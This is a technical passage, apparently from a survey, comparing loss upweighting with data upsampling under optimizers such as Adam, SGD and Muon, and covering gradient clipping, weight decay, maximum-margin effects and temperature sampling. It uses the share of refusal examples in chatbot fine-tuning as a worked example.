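Li, Dong and Airoldi confirmed in experiments that such weights matter in practice. They trained image models with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, and varied only the weights. They measured FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better models. FID ranged from 10.05 to 12.97 across six settings of their weighting, compared with 10.62 without weights. Weighting could clearly do harm under AdamW. The evidence that it could help was weaker, because the best setting's advantage disappeared when they generated the images with a different procedure.

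The same paper has a rough comparison of weighting and sampling. In the unweighted runs, the least noisy images made up 10.8% of the effective objective. In other runs, the experimenters sampled those images much more often but also cut their loss weights, which brought their share to 12.3%. The average FID was 10.62 in both. When they kept the new sampling but removed the weight cuts, the share rose to 40.3% and the FID fell to 8.97. So the results followed the combined emphasis from sampling and weighting, at least at a batch size of 128. But the settings were not exactly matched, and each had only three runs.

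In a second example, *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting models that learn from many series of numbers, such as electricity use and shop sales. Many of these models compute the loss in each series' original units. If one series has values ten times as large as another, the same relative mistake gives a squared error 100 times as large, so the units act as unintended loss weights.

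Stepka and colleagues trained a small transformer on three artificial series with hidden weights of 1, 10 and 100. Each batch held eight windows from every series, so only the weights differed. Under SGD, the model learned the highest-weighted series about 50 times faster than the lowest-weighted one. Under Adam, the error on the three series fell below a fixed threshold after about 10, 20 and 105 steps, still a tenfold gap. Without the hidden weights, Adam reached the threshold on all three in about 10 steps.

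They then trained four forecasting models with AdamW for 80,000 steps each. Removing the hidden weights lowered the main measure of forecast error in all 24 comparisons, with an average reduction of 18.8% on one large benchmark. The hidden weights can span several orders of magnitude, so weights of 5 and 0.918 should have a much smaller effect.

### Parameters that only refusals affect

Adam cancels a group's weight completely if only that group affects a parameter. Suppose every refusal gives some parameter the same gradient g, and all other examples give it a gradient of zero. Suppose also that v averages over enough steps to equal the long-run mean of the squared gradient, and that ε is negligible. With one example per batch, the average gradient divided by √v is

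no emphasis: 0.02·g / √(0.02·g²) = 0.141

upweighting: 0.02 × 5·g / √(0.02 × 25·g²) = 0.141

upsampling: 0.10·g / √(0.10·g²) = 0.316

A value of 1 would mean that the parameter moves by the full learning rate at every step. Upweighting gives √f regardless of the weight, because the weight multiplies every nonzero gradient for this parameter by the same factor (here 5), which Adam's normalization cancels. Upsampling gives √a, so the parameter moves 2.2 times as fast as with upweighting. Under SGD, the parameter would move at the same average speed with either method if the settings were matched.

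Larger batches shrink the difference. For a batch of B independent draws, the mean squared gradient is the single-example mean square divided by B, plus (1 − 1/B) times the square of the average gradient. The relative step is then

1 / √(1 + (1 − s)/(B·s))

where s is the share of refusals among the examples drawn, 2% with upweighting and 10% with upsampling.

| Batch size | Upweighting | Upsampling |
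|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.686 |
| 50 | 0.711 | 0.921 |
| 256 | 0.916 | 0.983 |

At a batch size of 256, nearly every batch contains refusals, so the parameter gets a similar gradient from each batch and moves at almost full speed. It would move just as fast without any emphasis on refusals, because the upweighting column also holds for a weight of 1. A quota has the same effect in smaller batches. If every batch of 50 contains exactly one refusal, the gradient is constant and the relative step is 1.

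Models that learn several tasks at once have many such parameters, because each task usually has its own output layers on top of a shared network. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, show that under Adam a task's loss weight cancels in that task's own layers but not in the shared ones. They also compared Adam with SGD plus momentum on two datasets of street and indoor scenes, using several methods for balancing tasks. No specialised balancing method trained with SGD matched Adam with equal task weights on every measure and beat it on at least one. The best balancing method could also change with the optimizer, so a ranking of weighting schemes under SGD may not hold under Adam.

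A chatbot has few parameters that only refusals affect. The closest are probably those for words that rarely occur outside refusals. But a developer could create the same situation by keeping separate Adam averages, m and v, for each group of data. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling a task's gradients is then ineffective, because the weight cancels when Adam divides that task's m by the square root of its v. Its experiments used separate optimizers and scaled each task's learning rate instead.

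### Parameters that all examples affect

Most parameters of a language model get gradients from both refusals and other examples. If those gradients are equally large, the variance formulas for SGD give a mean squared gradient 1.33 times as large under upweighting as under upsampling. The average gradient is the same under both methods, but √v is 1.15 times as large under upweighting, so with one example per batch, Adam's average step is about 13% shorter under upweighting.

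If this holds for all parameters, the steps shrink without changing direction, and a 15% higher learning rate makes up for the shrinkage. The refusals keep their 10% share of the average step. Higher target shares shorten the steps more, by 48% at a share of 25% and by 72% at 50%. A developer who tries several refusal weights at a fixed learning rate is therefore also changing the effective learning rate, and could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

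Larger batches also reduce the difference in step length if the gradients have a consistent direction. For example, if the average gradient is a tenth as large as a typical gradient from one example, the difference is 9% at a batch size of 50 and 4% at 256. If the average gradient is close to zero, as it may be late in training, the difference stays near 13% at any practical batch size.

In a real network, refusals affect some parameters much more than others. At a batch size of one, upweighting makes the average step 42% shorter than upsampling does for a parameter whose refusal gradients are three times as large as the rest. The step is 55% shorter (0.141 instead of 0.316) for a parameter that only refusals affect. It is 4% longer for a parameter that refusals don't affect, because the ordinary examples have weights below 1. With upweighting, Adam therefore makes smaller updates to the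 parameters that refusals affect most, which turns the average update slightly away from the direction the developer intended. Upsampling also enlarges v for those parameters, but by less.

### An early test on rare words

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, tested loss weights under Adam and SGD to find out why Adam trains language models so much faster. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, SGD made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam improved on both common and rare words. They found the same pattern in image classifiers when they made some classes much rarer than others.

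The explanation resembles the calculation for refusal-only parameters. Each class has its own parameter θ with a loss of θ²/2, multiplied by the class's share of the data, and training takes full-gradient steps at a learning rate of 1. For a class with a 2% share, each step removes 2% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so 13% is left after 100 steps. With a loss weight of 5, each step removes 10%, and almost nothing is left after 100 steps. Sign descent, which moves every parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, takes equally long steps for rare and common classes, and Adam behaves similarly. A loss weight can therefore speed up a rare class under gradient descent, but rarity doesn't slow the class under sign descent or Adam.

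The experiments fit this account. Kunstner and colleagues tested a small language model, a linear model and two image classifiers, weighting each class by either one over its share of the data or one over the square root of its share. For refusals at 2%, the first rule would set a ratio of 49 to 1 and the second 7 to 1. With the square-root weights, SGD consistently reached a lower unweighted loss than it did without weights. The inverse-share weights helped SGD on two of the four problems and could do worse than no weights on the other two. Adding weights to Adam brought no improvement over Adam alone, though the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

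This is good evidence that Adam doesn't need loss weights to make progress on rare classes. It is less relevant to a developer who wants refusals to count for 10%, because the experimenters scored every model on the original loss, which could easily rise when weights shift a model towards rare classes. The experiments also did not include upsampling.

### Rare examples and short averaging windows

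The calculations above hold only if v averages over many refusals. With β₂ = 0.999, v averages over about 1,000 steps, but language-model developers sometimes set β₂ to 0.95, which shortens the window to about 20. If the batch size is one and 2% of examples are refusals, they are 50 steps apart on average, so with the shorter window v has mostly decayed by the time the next one arrives. That refusal's gradient then raises v sharply, which shrinks the step.

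This example assumes that only refusals affect the parameter, that refusals are evenly spaced, and that there is no momentum (β₁ = 0). With β₂ = 0.95, the relative step falls from 0.141 to 0.086 with upweighting and from 0.316 to 0.283 with upsampling. The loss weight still cancels, and upsampling now moves the parameter 3.3 times as fast as upweighting does.

A short window can also change where training ends up. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analyses the score a model gives a single token. Training pushes the score up strongly when the token is the right answer and down a little at every other step. Because v is largest just after the token appears, Adam shrinks the upward push most, and the downward pushes grow as v decays. The token's predicted probability then settles below its true frequency. Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix this, since it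 shrinks both pushes by the same factor.

For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar solves the case without momentum. If κ is the interval divided by the length of the window, the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency approaches

κ / (2·(exp(κ/2) − 1))

for long intervals. This is 77% at κ = 1, 22% at κ = 5 and 3% at κ = 10.

Matched upsampling and upweighting can have different endpoints under Adam, even at a tiny learning rate. This happens in a very simple model that ignores the request and learns only how common a word is. The word opens every refusal and appears nowhere else, each batch has one example, and both methods aim for a probability of 10%. With β₂ = 0.95, upsampled refusals arrive every 10 steps and the word's probability settles at 9.0%, while upweighted refusals still arrive every 50 steps and it settles at 5.2%. With β₂ = 0.999, the values are 10.0% and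 9.9%.

The gap is probably larger in practice, because refusals don't arrive at regular intervals. Kar found that random arrivals made the underestimate much worse when κ was 2 or more, and κ is 2.5 in the upweighted case. Kar also trained a small language model with batches of 256. For tokens expected to appear less than once in 20 batches, the model typically predicted about 7% of their true frequency with β₂ = 0.95, and about 94% with β₂ = 0.999. Larger batches also reduce the underestimate, as does AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that uses the highest value v has reached so far.

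At a batch size of 50, 64% of batches contain a refusal even at the natural share, so refusals as a whole aren't rare in this sense, but a particular kind of refusal may be. If 20 of the 100,000 examples decline one specific type of request, one appears about once in 100 batches. With β₂ = 0.95, κ is then 5. Applying a loss weight doesn't change κ, but showing those examples five times as often lowers it to 1.

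### Sign-based optimizers and Muon

Sign descent is the simplest optimizer that discards the size of the gradient. With one example per batch, a loss weight has no effect on it, because multiplying a gradient by 5 leaves its sign unchanged. Upsampling still has an effect, because it changes how often each sign occurs.

In larger batches, weights can change the sign of a parameter's update. Suppose one refusal pushes a parameter up with a strength of 1, and the other 49 examples together push it down with a strength of 3. The parameter goes down without weights, but the matched weights change the strengths to 5 and 2.76, so it goes up. Weights cannot change the sign in batches that contain no refusals. Kar proves that, in a model made up only of token scores, sign descent keeps lowering the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches. At a batch size of 20, refusals appear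 in 33% of batches with upweighting and 88% with upsampling.

Lion, a more practical sign-based optimizer, takes the sign of a mixture of the current gradient and a running average of past gradients. The gradient from a heavily weighted refusal stays in that average for a while, so the weight can affect later steps even at a batch size of one.

Muon, a newer optimizer for a network's weight matrices, normalises the update to each matrix as a whole instead of parameter by parameter. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and makes the update about equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. A constant factor on the loss cancels, as it does under Adam. Unequal loss weights can still change the update because they enter the running average before the normalisation.

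Researchers have studied Muon on rare data, but mostly without upweighting or upsampling it. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analyses a single training step in a simple model that stores facts. In that setting, Muon learns rare and common facts at nearly the same rate, while Adam can be very uneven if the model's internal representations of the facts overlap. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes other work in which Muon did better on minority groups early in training. Neither result compares loss weights with upsampling. Loss weights may do little to speed up training with Muon, as Kunstner and colleagues found with Adam, but a developer who wants a different objective would still have to set it.

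### Gradient clipping

Developers often clip the batch gradient, limiting its length so that an unusual batch doesn't derail training. If the length exceeds the limit, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by limit/length before the optimizer receives it. So if loss weights make a batch's gradient five times as long as the limit, clipping divides it by five.

With one example per batch, clipping can undo upweighting entirely. Suppose every unweighted gradient is as long as the clipping limit. A weight of 5 makes a refusal's gradient five times as long, and clipping cuts it back to its original length. Other examples have a weight of 0.918, so their gradients stay under the limit. Refusals then contribute 0.02 to the objective and the rest contribute 0.90, so the refusals' share is 2.2% instead of 10%. Upsampling doesn't lengthen each refusal's gradient, so clipping doesn't shorten it and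 refusals keep their 10% share. Clipping can also undo upweighting at larger batch sizes if the data loader fills each batch from a single source, as Ray's mixing tool can do by default.

In a mixed batch, clipping scales down every example's contribution by the same factor, so the weights keep their effect within the batch. Stepka and colleagues tested an extreme version by rescaling every batch gradient to a length of 1. The highest-weighted series still came first and the lowest-weighted last, under both SGD and Adam. However, each of their batches had the same number of windows from every series, so they did not test what happens when the mix varies from batch to batch.

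The length of the batch gradient varies more with upweighting than with upsampling. In random batches of 50, the refusals' total weight averages 5 under both methods, but its standard deviation is 4.9 with upweighting and 2.1 with upsampling. Suppose that the refusals' gradients all point the same way, that the other gradients cancel out, and that the clipping limit is twice the average gradient length. With upweighting, clipping then shortens the gradient of every batch with three or more refusals, which is about 8% of batches, and removes 10% of the refusals' total gradient. With upsampling, it removes only 0.3%.

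Clipping can also prevent a constant factor on the losses from fully cancelling under Adam. Doubling all the losses pushes more batch gradients over a fixed clipping limit, and those batches then count for less relative to the others. To keep the two runs equivalent, the developer would have to double the limit too. If every batch gradient already exceeds the limit, the factor has no effect even under SGD, because clipping scales all the gradients to the same length.

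### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, and a loss weight can change how strong that pull is compared with the data. The traditional form is an L2 penalty, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Under SGD the step becomes

θ ← θ − η·(g + λ·θ)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Multiplying the data loss by c multiplies g but leaves λ·θ alone, so the penalty counts for less. With weights of 49 and 1, the penalty is only about half as strong relative to the data. The matched weights leave the average gradient the same as under upsampling, so under SGD they also preserve the balance with the penalty.

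AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient:

θ ← (1 − η·λ)·θ − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

In AdamW, multiplying the loss by a constant changes neither the gradient-based step nor the weight decay. With ordinary Adam and an L2 penalty added to the loss, the penalty's gradient λ·θ enters m and v together with the data gradient, so scaling up the data loss weakens the penalty.

Under AdamW, upweighting and upsampling can balance the data against weight decay differently even when the loss weights match the sampling shares, because their steps differ in length while the decay stays the same. At a batch size of one, a parameter with equally large gradients from all examples takes steps 13% shorter under upweighting, so the decay is about 15% stronger relative to the steps. For a parameter that only refusals affect, a steady gradient balances the decay when θ equals the relative step divided by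 λ. With λ = 0.1, the parameter stops at a distance of 1.4 from zero under upweighting and 3.2 under upsampling. At a batch size of 256, the distances are 9.2 and 9.8. Real gradients usually shrink as the model learns, so many parameters would stop closer to zero.

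## Experiments on classifiers, early and late in training

Loss upweighting and data upsampling take different individual training steps even with matched settings, but whether they produce different models depends largely on how long training lasts. In two direct comparisons on ordinary prediction tasks, upsampling did better than upweighting, though neither comparison was quite fair. When training lasts long enough for a classifier to fit every example, loss weights can lose almost all of their effect, and in theory extra copies of examples usually do too.

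### Direct comparisons

An and colleagues tested both methods on a bank's marketing records, using a classifier to predict whether a client would open a term deposit. Of the clients, 4,640 opened one and 36,548 did not, so the natural share of openers was 11.3%. The target share was 50%, which makes the matched weights 4.4 for openers and 0.56 for the rest. The team trained a three-layer network for 5 epochs with batches of 100 and Adam's default settings, and averaged 10 runs.

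The experiment measured each model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random client who opened a deposit above a random client who didn't. The score was 0.952 with upsampling, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.928 with neither, so weighting helped much less than upsampling. This may be because class weights mainly shift the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", while ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking. But upsampling shifts that point too, so its higher score needs another explanation.

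One possible explanation is that the upsampled model trained for longer. Copying the smaller class until the two are equal makes the dataset 77% larger, so it took 77% more steps if an epoch was a pass over the enlarged dataset. Another is that loss weights shorten Adam's steps, here by up to 37% if gradients are equally large in both classes, and An and colleagues don't report tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

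Their other test was a regression on median house values in California. They kept 1,726 areas with values above $400,000 and 11,767 with values below $200,000, and again aimed for equal shares. They trained a three-layer network with Adam for 400 epochs, which is not a short run. The average error over 10 runs was about 104,000 without correction and 80,000 with upsampling. With loss weights it was between 90,000 and 94,000, depending on whether they set the weights for a ratio of 7, 9 or 12 between the groups (the true ratio is 6.8). These figures are probably root mean squared errors in dollars. The paper labels them mean squared errors, but that would mean a typical error of about $300. Upsampling also gave the most consistent results across runs, though it may again have had more steps, about 74% more by the same reasoning.

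### Loss weights that fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained convolutional classifiers for much longer, using SGD for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In each run they either lowered the loss weight on one class by a factor of between 2 and 256 or left the weights equal. They ran each of the 17 settings with nine random seeds.

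Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but the effect then shrank. After 1,000 epochs, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the share of images labelled as dogs, whether the images showed cats and dogs, other objects or random noise. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while models with the same weights but different seeds agreed 78% of the time. The weights therefore seem to have mattered no more than the seed, although the 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over its nine seeds, which removes some random variation.

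The result held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, which the network could still memorise. It also held when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they weighted one class differently from the rest and applied the same weights when measuring accuracy. Weighting helped early in training, but the benefit then wore off.

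Several common training choices changed the outcome:

- An L2 penalty of 0.001 preserved some of the weights' effect after 1,000 epochs.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.
- A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights at the end. Without batch normalisation, it behaved like the ordinary network.
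- Adam gave the same fading as SGD, though Byrd and Lipton report no variation across seeds for that test.

### The maximum-margin argument

The fading follows from the shape of the usual classification loss. Define an example's margin u as its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Once u is large, the loss is close to exp(−u), and a loss weight w turns it into

w·exp(−u) = exp(−(u − ln w)).

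A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 5, or about 1.6. Five copies of the example contribute 5·exp(−u), so they have this effect too.

When the model gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, which increases all the margins. The margins grow without limit while the 1.6 stays fixed, so the weight matters less and less. The examples with the smallest margins also come to dominate the loss. An example with a margin of 1 has 2.7 times the loss of one with a margin of 2, but if both margins grow tenfold, the factor is 22,000. In the end only the examples nearest the boundary affect its position, and it settles as far from them as possible, giving the maximum-margin classifier. As Byrd and Lipton point out, this boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights or the number of copies.

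To see this with refusals, suppose that one number, x, measures how harmful a request looks. All 2,000 refusals are at x = 1 and all 98,000 other examples are at x = −1. The model refuses when x is above a boundary c, and its score is r·(x − c), where r is the steepness. With a target share of 10%, the objective is

0.10·exp(−r·(1 − c)) + 0.90·exp(−r·(1 + c)).

For a given steepness, the best boundary is c = ln(0.90/0.10)/(2r), or 1.10/r. Without emphasis it is ln(0.98/0.02)/(2r), or 1.95/r.

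| Steepness r | Boundary without emphasis | Boundary at a 10% target share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.097 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.011 |

At low steepness, emphasis makes the model refuse many more borderline requests. As the steepness grows, both boundaries approach the midpoint, zero. But the steepness grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling it can require going from a thousand steps to a million.

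The table also explains most of what Byrd and Lipton saw. An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing, so the steepness stays finite and the weights keep some effect. Stopping early does the same. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation is harder to explain, because the networks that used it still had large parameters in their last layer. Byrd and Lipton leave the mechanism open. They object to relying on an L2 penalty because the developer would then control the strength of the emphasis through a setting meant for something else.

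### Where the argument holds

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that, when a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution for any weights that stay between two positive limits. The distance to that solution shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Training gets there sooner if the heaviest weights are on the examples nearest the final boundary.

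If no straight boundary separates the data, training cannot remove the loss on some examples. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then permanently affect the part of the solution that those examples determine. For neural networks, they prove only that the margin approaches its largest possible value as the penalty on the parameters vanishes. Two networks with that margin could still disagree on new inputs, so the proof doesn't establish that networks trained with different loss weights end up the same. It also excludes networks with bias terms and assumes that training gets close to the objective's minimum.

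The argument also requires a loss that falls exponentially. Suppose the loss were 1/u for positive margins. The objective for the refusal example would be

(1/r)·(0.10/(1 − c) + 0.90/(1 + c))

and r no longer affects the best boundary. That boundary is at 0.5 with a target share of 10% and at 0.75 without emphasis, however steep the score becomes. A loss with a polynomial tail like this one would make both weights and copies count permanently. Language models use cross-entropy, which has an exponential tail.

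Adam can reach a different maximum-margin solution from SGD, because "maximum margin" means the largest margin for parameters of a given size, and size can be measured in several ways. SGD maximises the margin for a given length of the parameter vector, while full-batch Adam with ε set to zero maximises it for a given largest absolute parameter value. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) showed that Adam with one example per batch can reach a solution different from both, depending on the data. In an experiment on 10 random points in 50 dimensions, Adam moved closer to its full-batch solution as the batch size increased from 1 to 10.

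Baek and colleagues didn't test weights or copies, but their formula for β₂ close to 1 shows how each would enter. In the limit, each parameter is proportional to

Σ c_i·x_i / √(Σ c_i²·x_i²)

where x_i is the value in example i that the parameter multiplies, with its sign flipped for one of the two classes, and c_i is the example's share of the gradient late in training. A loss weight rescales an example's gradient, which changes only how c_i comes about, so the formula stays the same. With k_i copies of an example, the copies' gradients add up in the numerator, but Adam squares them one at a time in the denominator, so c_i² becomes c_i²/k_i there. Copies can therefore change where per-sample Adam ends up in a way that weights can't. This is the long-run counterpart of the faster movement that upsampling gives to parameters that only refusals affect.

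Even this difference may be temporary. On fully fitted data the gradients keep shrinking and eventually become small compared with Adam's ε. Baek and colleagues cite a proof that Adam with a nonzero ε approaches the same maximum-margin solution as gradient descent. They note that earlier proofs about weighted gradient descent (by Xu and colleagues, and by Zhai and colleagues in a 2023 paper on generalised reweighting) typically assume weights that are constant or converge. For one special kind of dataset, Baek and colleagues extend the conclusion to weights that keep changing between two positive bounds.

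### Removing examples and adding new ones

Changing which examples are in the dataset can move a maximum-margin boundary. If the ordinary requests in the refusal example were spread out, with the nearest at x = −1, cutting them from 98,000 to 18,000 would have an 82% chance of removing the nearest one. If the closest remaining request were at −1.4, the boundary would move from 0 to −0.2, and the model would refuse more requests.

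A new refusal at x = 0.6 would move the boundary by the same amount, but another copy of a refusal at x = 1 would not move it. Neither would a new refusal at 1.5, because the model already handles it easily. So a rewritten harmful request adds something that a copy doesn't only if it is harder than the examples already in the set, or differs from them in a way that a single number can't capture. The effect of a single new example also takes time to appear. With 2,000 refusals at x = 1, one refusal at 0.6 has more influence than all of them together only once the steepness exceeds 19.

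When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the cat and dog data, the trained network labelled more test images as the other class. Lowering the loss weight on the larger class by the same factor didn't restore the balance. They suggest subsampling as an alternative to loss weights when the training set is large enough.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compares subsampling with weighting on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. Most blond people in the photographs are women, so a model can do well on average by using signs of gender, but it then fails on blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each combination of hair colour and gender by the inverse of its share of the training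 data, and measured the error rate in the group where the model did worst.

The smallest weighted network didn't fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 25.6%. As the network got wider, its training error fell to zero and its worst-group error rose above 60%. Subsampling, which cut every group to the size of the smallest, used only 3.4% of the data and gave a large network a worst-group error of 15.1%. The 15.1% and 25.6% results differ in both method and model size. Between large networks, subsampling's advantage is far bigger, at 15.1% against more than 60%.

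Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a network has to memorise. A large network that relies on gender gets most of the training set right and has to memorise only the exceptions. When hair is the noisier signal, a network that relies on it has to memorise more examples in total, including some from every group. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, it favours relying on gender. Loss weights don't change how many examples each solution has to memorise, but subsampling does, because it removes most of the examples for which gender is a useful shortcut. In simulations with 3,000 examples, large models did worse than small ones on the rare groups when those groups made up 10% of the data, but not when the groups were equal in size.

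Refusal data could have a similar problem. Alarming words are common in harmful requests and rare in harmless ones, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees them and memorise the few harmless exceptions, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Upweighting those exceptions would not prevent this if the model fits them all anyway.

What about upsampling? Idrissi and colleagues tested it against subsampling on four datasets, using a sampler that drew every group equally often. They fine-tuned image networks with SGD on Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and CelebA, and BERT with AdamW on MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (toxic comments). For each method and dataset they tried 50 combinations of settings, with five runs of each, and used a validation set to choose the settings and the stopping point. The table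 gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upsampling | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |

With careful tuning, upsampling and subsampling were about equally good. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average accuracy fell by 12 points with upsampling, to 66.4%, and by 1.5 points with subsampling, to 77.3%. Ordinary training fell to 64.1%, so upsampling lost about half its advantage over ordinary training. This is the best evidence here that the effect of upsampling weakens in long training, much as the effect of loss weights does. On Waterbirds, the best upsampled model had strong weight decay and stopped after 3 epochs, while the best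 subsampled model trained for 175 epochs.

Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that early-stopped upsampling is a kind of subsampling, since training may stop before the sampler has drawn many of the majority examples. They calculate that the best CelebA model had been trained on only 44% of the majority examples after 3 epochs. But if an epoch has as many draws as there are training examples, 44% is the figure for one epoch, and the figure for three would be about 83%. Their table of best settings gives about six epochs for that model, enough to cover nearly all the majority examples. So leaving data out probably doesn't explain why upsampling worked on CelebA.

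Subsampling can randomly delete most of a small group within a large class. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes but ignored the groups within them, subsampling averaged 69.6%, below ordinary training, while upsampling averaged 76.2%. A developer who cuts ordinary data at random to raise the share of refusals could likewise lose the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and end up with more over-refusal.

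### Retraining only the last layer

Many classifiers fall between the extremes of fitting every training example and having unlimited data. One common case is last-layer retraining, in which a developer freezes a large network and retrains only its final linear layer on a small balanced or reweighted dataset. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) found that loss weights still work in this case but have to be larger than usual.

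They analysed two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let p be the share of the smaller class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. To give both classes the same error rate, the usual weight on the smaller class is (1 − p)/p, with a weight of 1 on the other. Stromberg and colleagues derive the larger weight

(1 − p)/p + ((1 − p)/p − 1)·δ/(2p − δ)

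which is valid when δ is below 2p. Above that, the smaller class has the higher error rate at any weight.

For refusals at 2% of 100,000 examples, the formula gives a weight of 65 with 1,000 features and 97 with 2,000, instead of the usual 49, to make the error rates equal. With 4,000 features or more, no weight is large enough to do this. Equal error rates are a stricter requirement than a target share of 10%. The formula also assumes that every feature varies equally within a class, but in real networks most of the variation is in a few directions.

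In this setting, subsampling does worse than weighting. When the smaller class makes up 20% of the data, δ is 0.2 and the two class centres are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% with the best weight, 7, and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling leaves fewer examples for estimating the same number of parameters. Duplicating examples in proportion to their weights would give the same classifier as weighting, because the squared loss has a single minimum here. So the poor results of loss weighting in Sagawa and colleagues' large networks don't carry over to models that can't fit all their data.

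Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs. They counted as features only the few directions that held 99% of the variation, a method they describe as a heuristic. With 20 retraining examples from CelebA, the formula's weight for straight hair was 5.3, and it gave a clearly lower error in the worse class than the usual weight of 3.8. With 1,000 examples, the two weights were almost the same and neither was the best, possibly because the retraining and test photographs differed slightly.

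### How far this applies to language models

Language models are usually trained under conditions where loss weights and extra copies of data still affect the result. In pretraining, the same opening words can continue in many ways, so even an ideal model keeps some loss after most openings. A model that sees the text only once also has little chance to memorise it. This resembles training on data that no boundary can separate, where Xu and colleagues found that weights have a permanent effect.

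Fine-tuning is closer to the classifier experiments, because it uses less data and may repeat it. But developers typically fine-tuned BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, and in Byrd and Lipton's test it took more than 100 epochs for the effect of the most extreme weights to disappear. Idrissi and colleagues got their best upsampled BERT models after 2 or 3 epochs. On CivilComments, the best one was 10.7 points more accurate on the worst group than an ordinarily trained model.

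The choice between refusing and answering may be easier to fit than the wording of a reply, so the effect of emphasizing refusals could fade sooner than these figures suggest. In the one-number example, a model with a steepness of 7 gives the correct label a probability above 99% on every training example. At that steepness, emphasizing refusals to a 10% target share still moves the boundary from 0.28 to 0.16, but doubling their loss weight from there moves it by only another 0.05. Replacing 200 of the 2,000 refusals with harder ones at x = 0.6 moves it by 0.07.

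## Experiments with language models on unbalanced data

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of upweighting and upsampling in a language model, using a translation experiment. The upsampled models learned the scarcer language faster but overfitted it when the upsampling was strong. Most other experiments on unbalanced text either test one method at a time or use loss weights learned in a small model as sampling proportions for a large one.

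### Temperature sampling

Some languages have far more text online than others. The web dataset mC4 has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili. Instead of choosing a target share for each language by hand, developers often use temperature sampling, which derives all the shares from the dataset sizes and one number τ, the temperature:

share of language i = n_i^(1/τ) / Σ n_j^(1/τ)

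Here n_i is the amount of data in language i. A temperature of 1 gives the natural shares, and higher temperatures bring the shares closer to equal. In the refusal example, a temperature of 1.77 would give refusals a 10% share.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, applies the same formula to languages and data sources. Its final models use exponents of 0.5 and 0.25 (temperatures of 2 and 4). Equal shares scored best in one evaluation, but the team chose milder settings that worked well on every source.

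### The translation experiment

Li and colleagues trained models to translate from English into two languages at once. One was Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, and the other was Czech, with 56 million, or French, with 40 million. They upsampled Romanian at temperatures of 2, 3 and 5, then trained other models at the natural shares with loss weights meant to match. For Romanian and Czech, the formulas give:

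| Temperature | Romanian share | Matched weight on Romanian | Second moment, upweighting ÷ upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 17 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 28.8% | 27 | 8.3 |

The last column assumes equally long gradients in both languages. A temperature of 2 comes close to the refusal example.

Li and colleagues measured how much the length of the gradient varied between batches. In the runs with Czech and Romanian, the variance was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with upsampling. The loss on held-out Romanian text also fell faster with upsampling at every temperature, and the gap between the methods widened as the temperature rose. The temperature had little effect on the language with more data.

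In the runs with French, upsampling at temperatures of 3 and 5 made the models overfit Romanian. They got worse on new Romanian sentences while still improving on French. Li and colleagues also report that both methods reach the same validation loss given enough steps. If that includes the overfitted settings, the weighted models must have overfitted too, but later.

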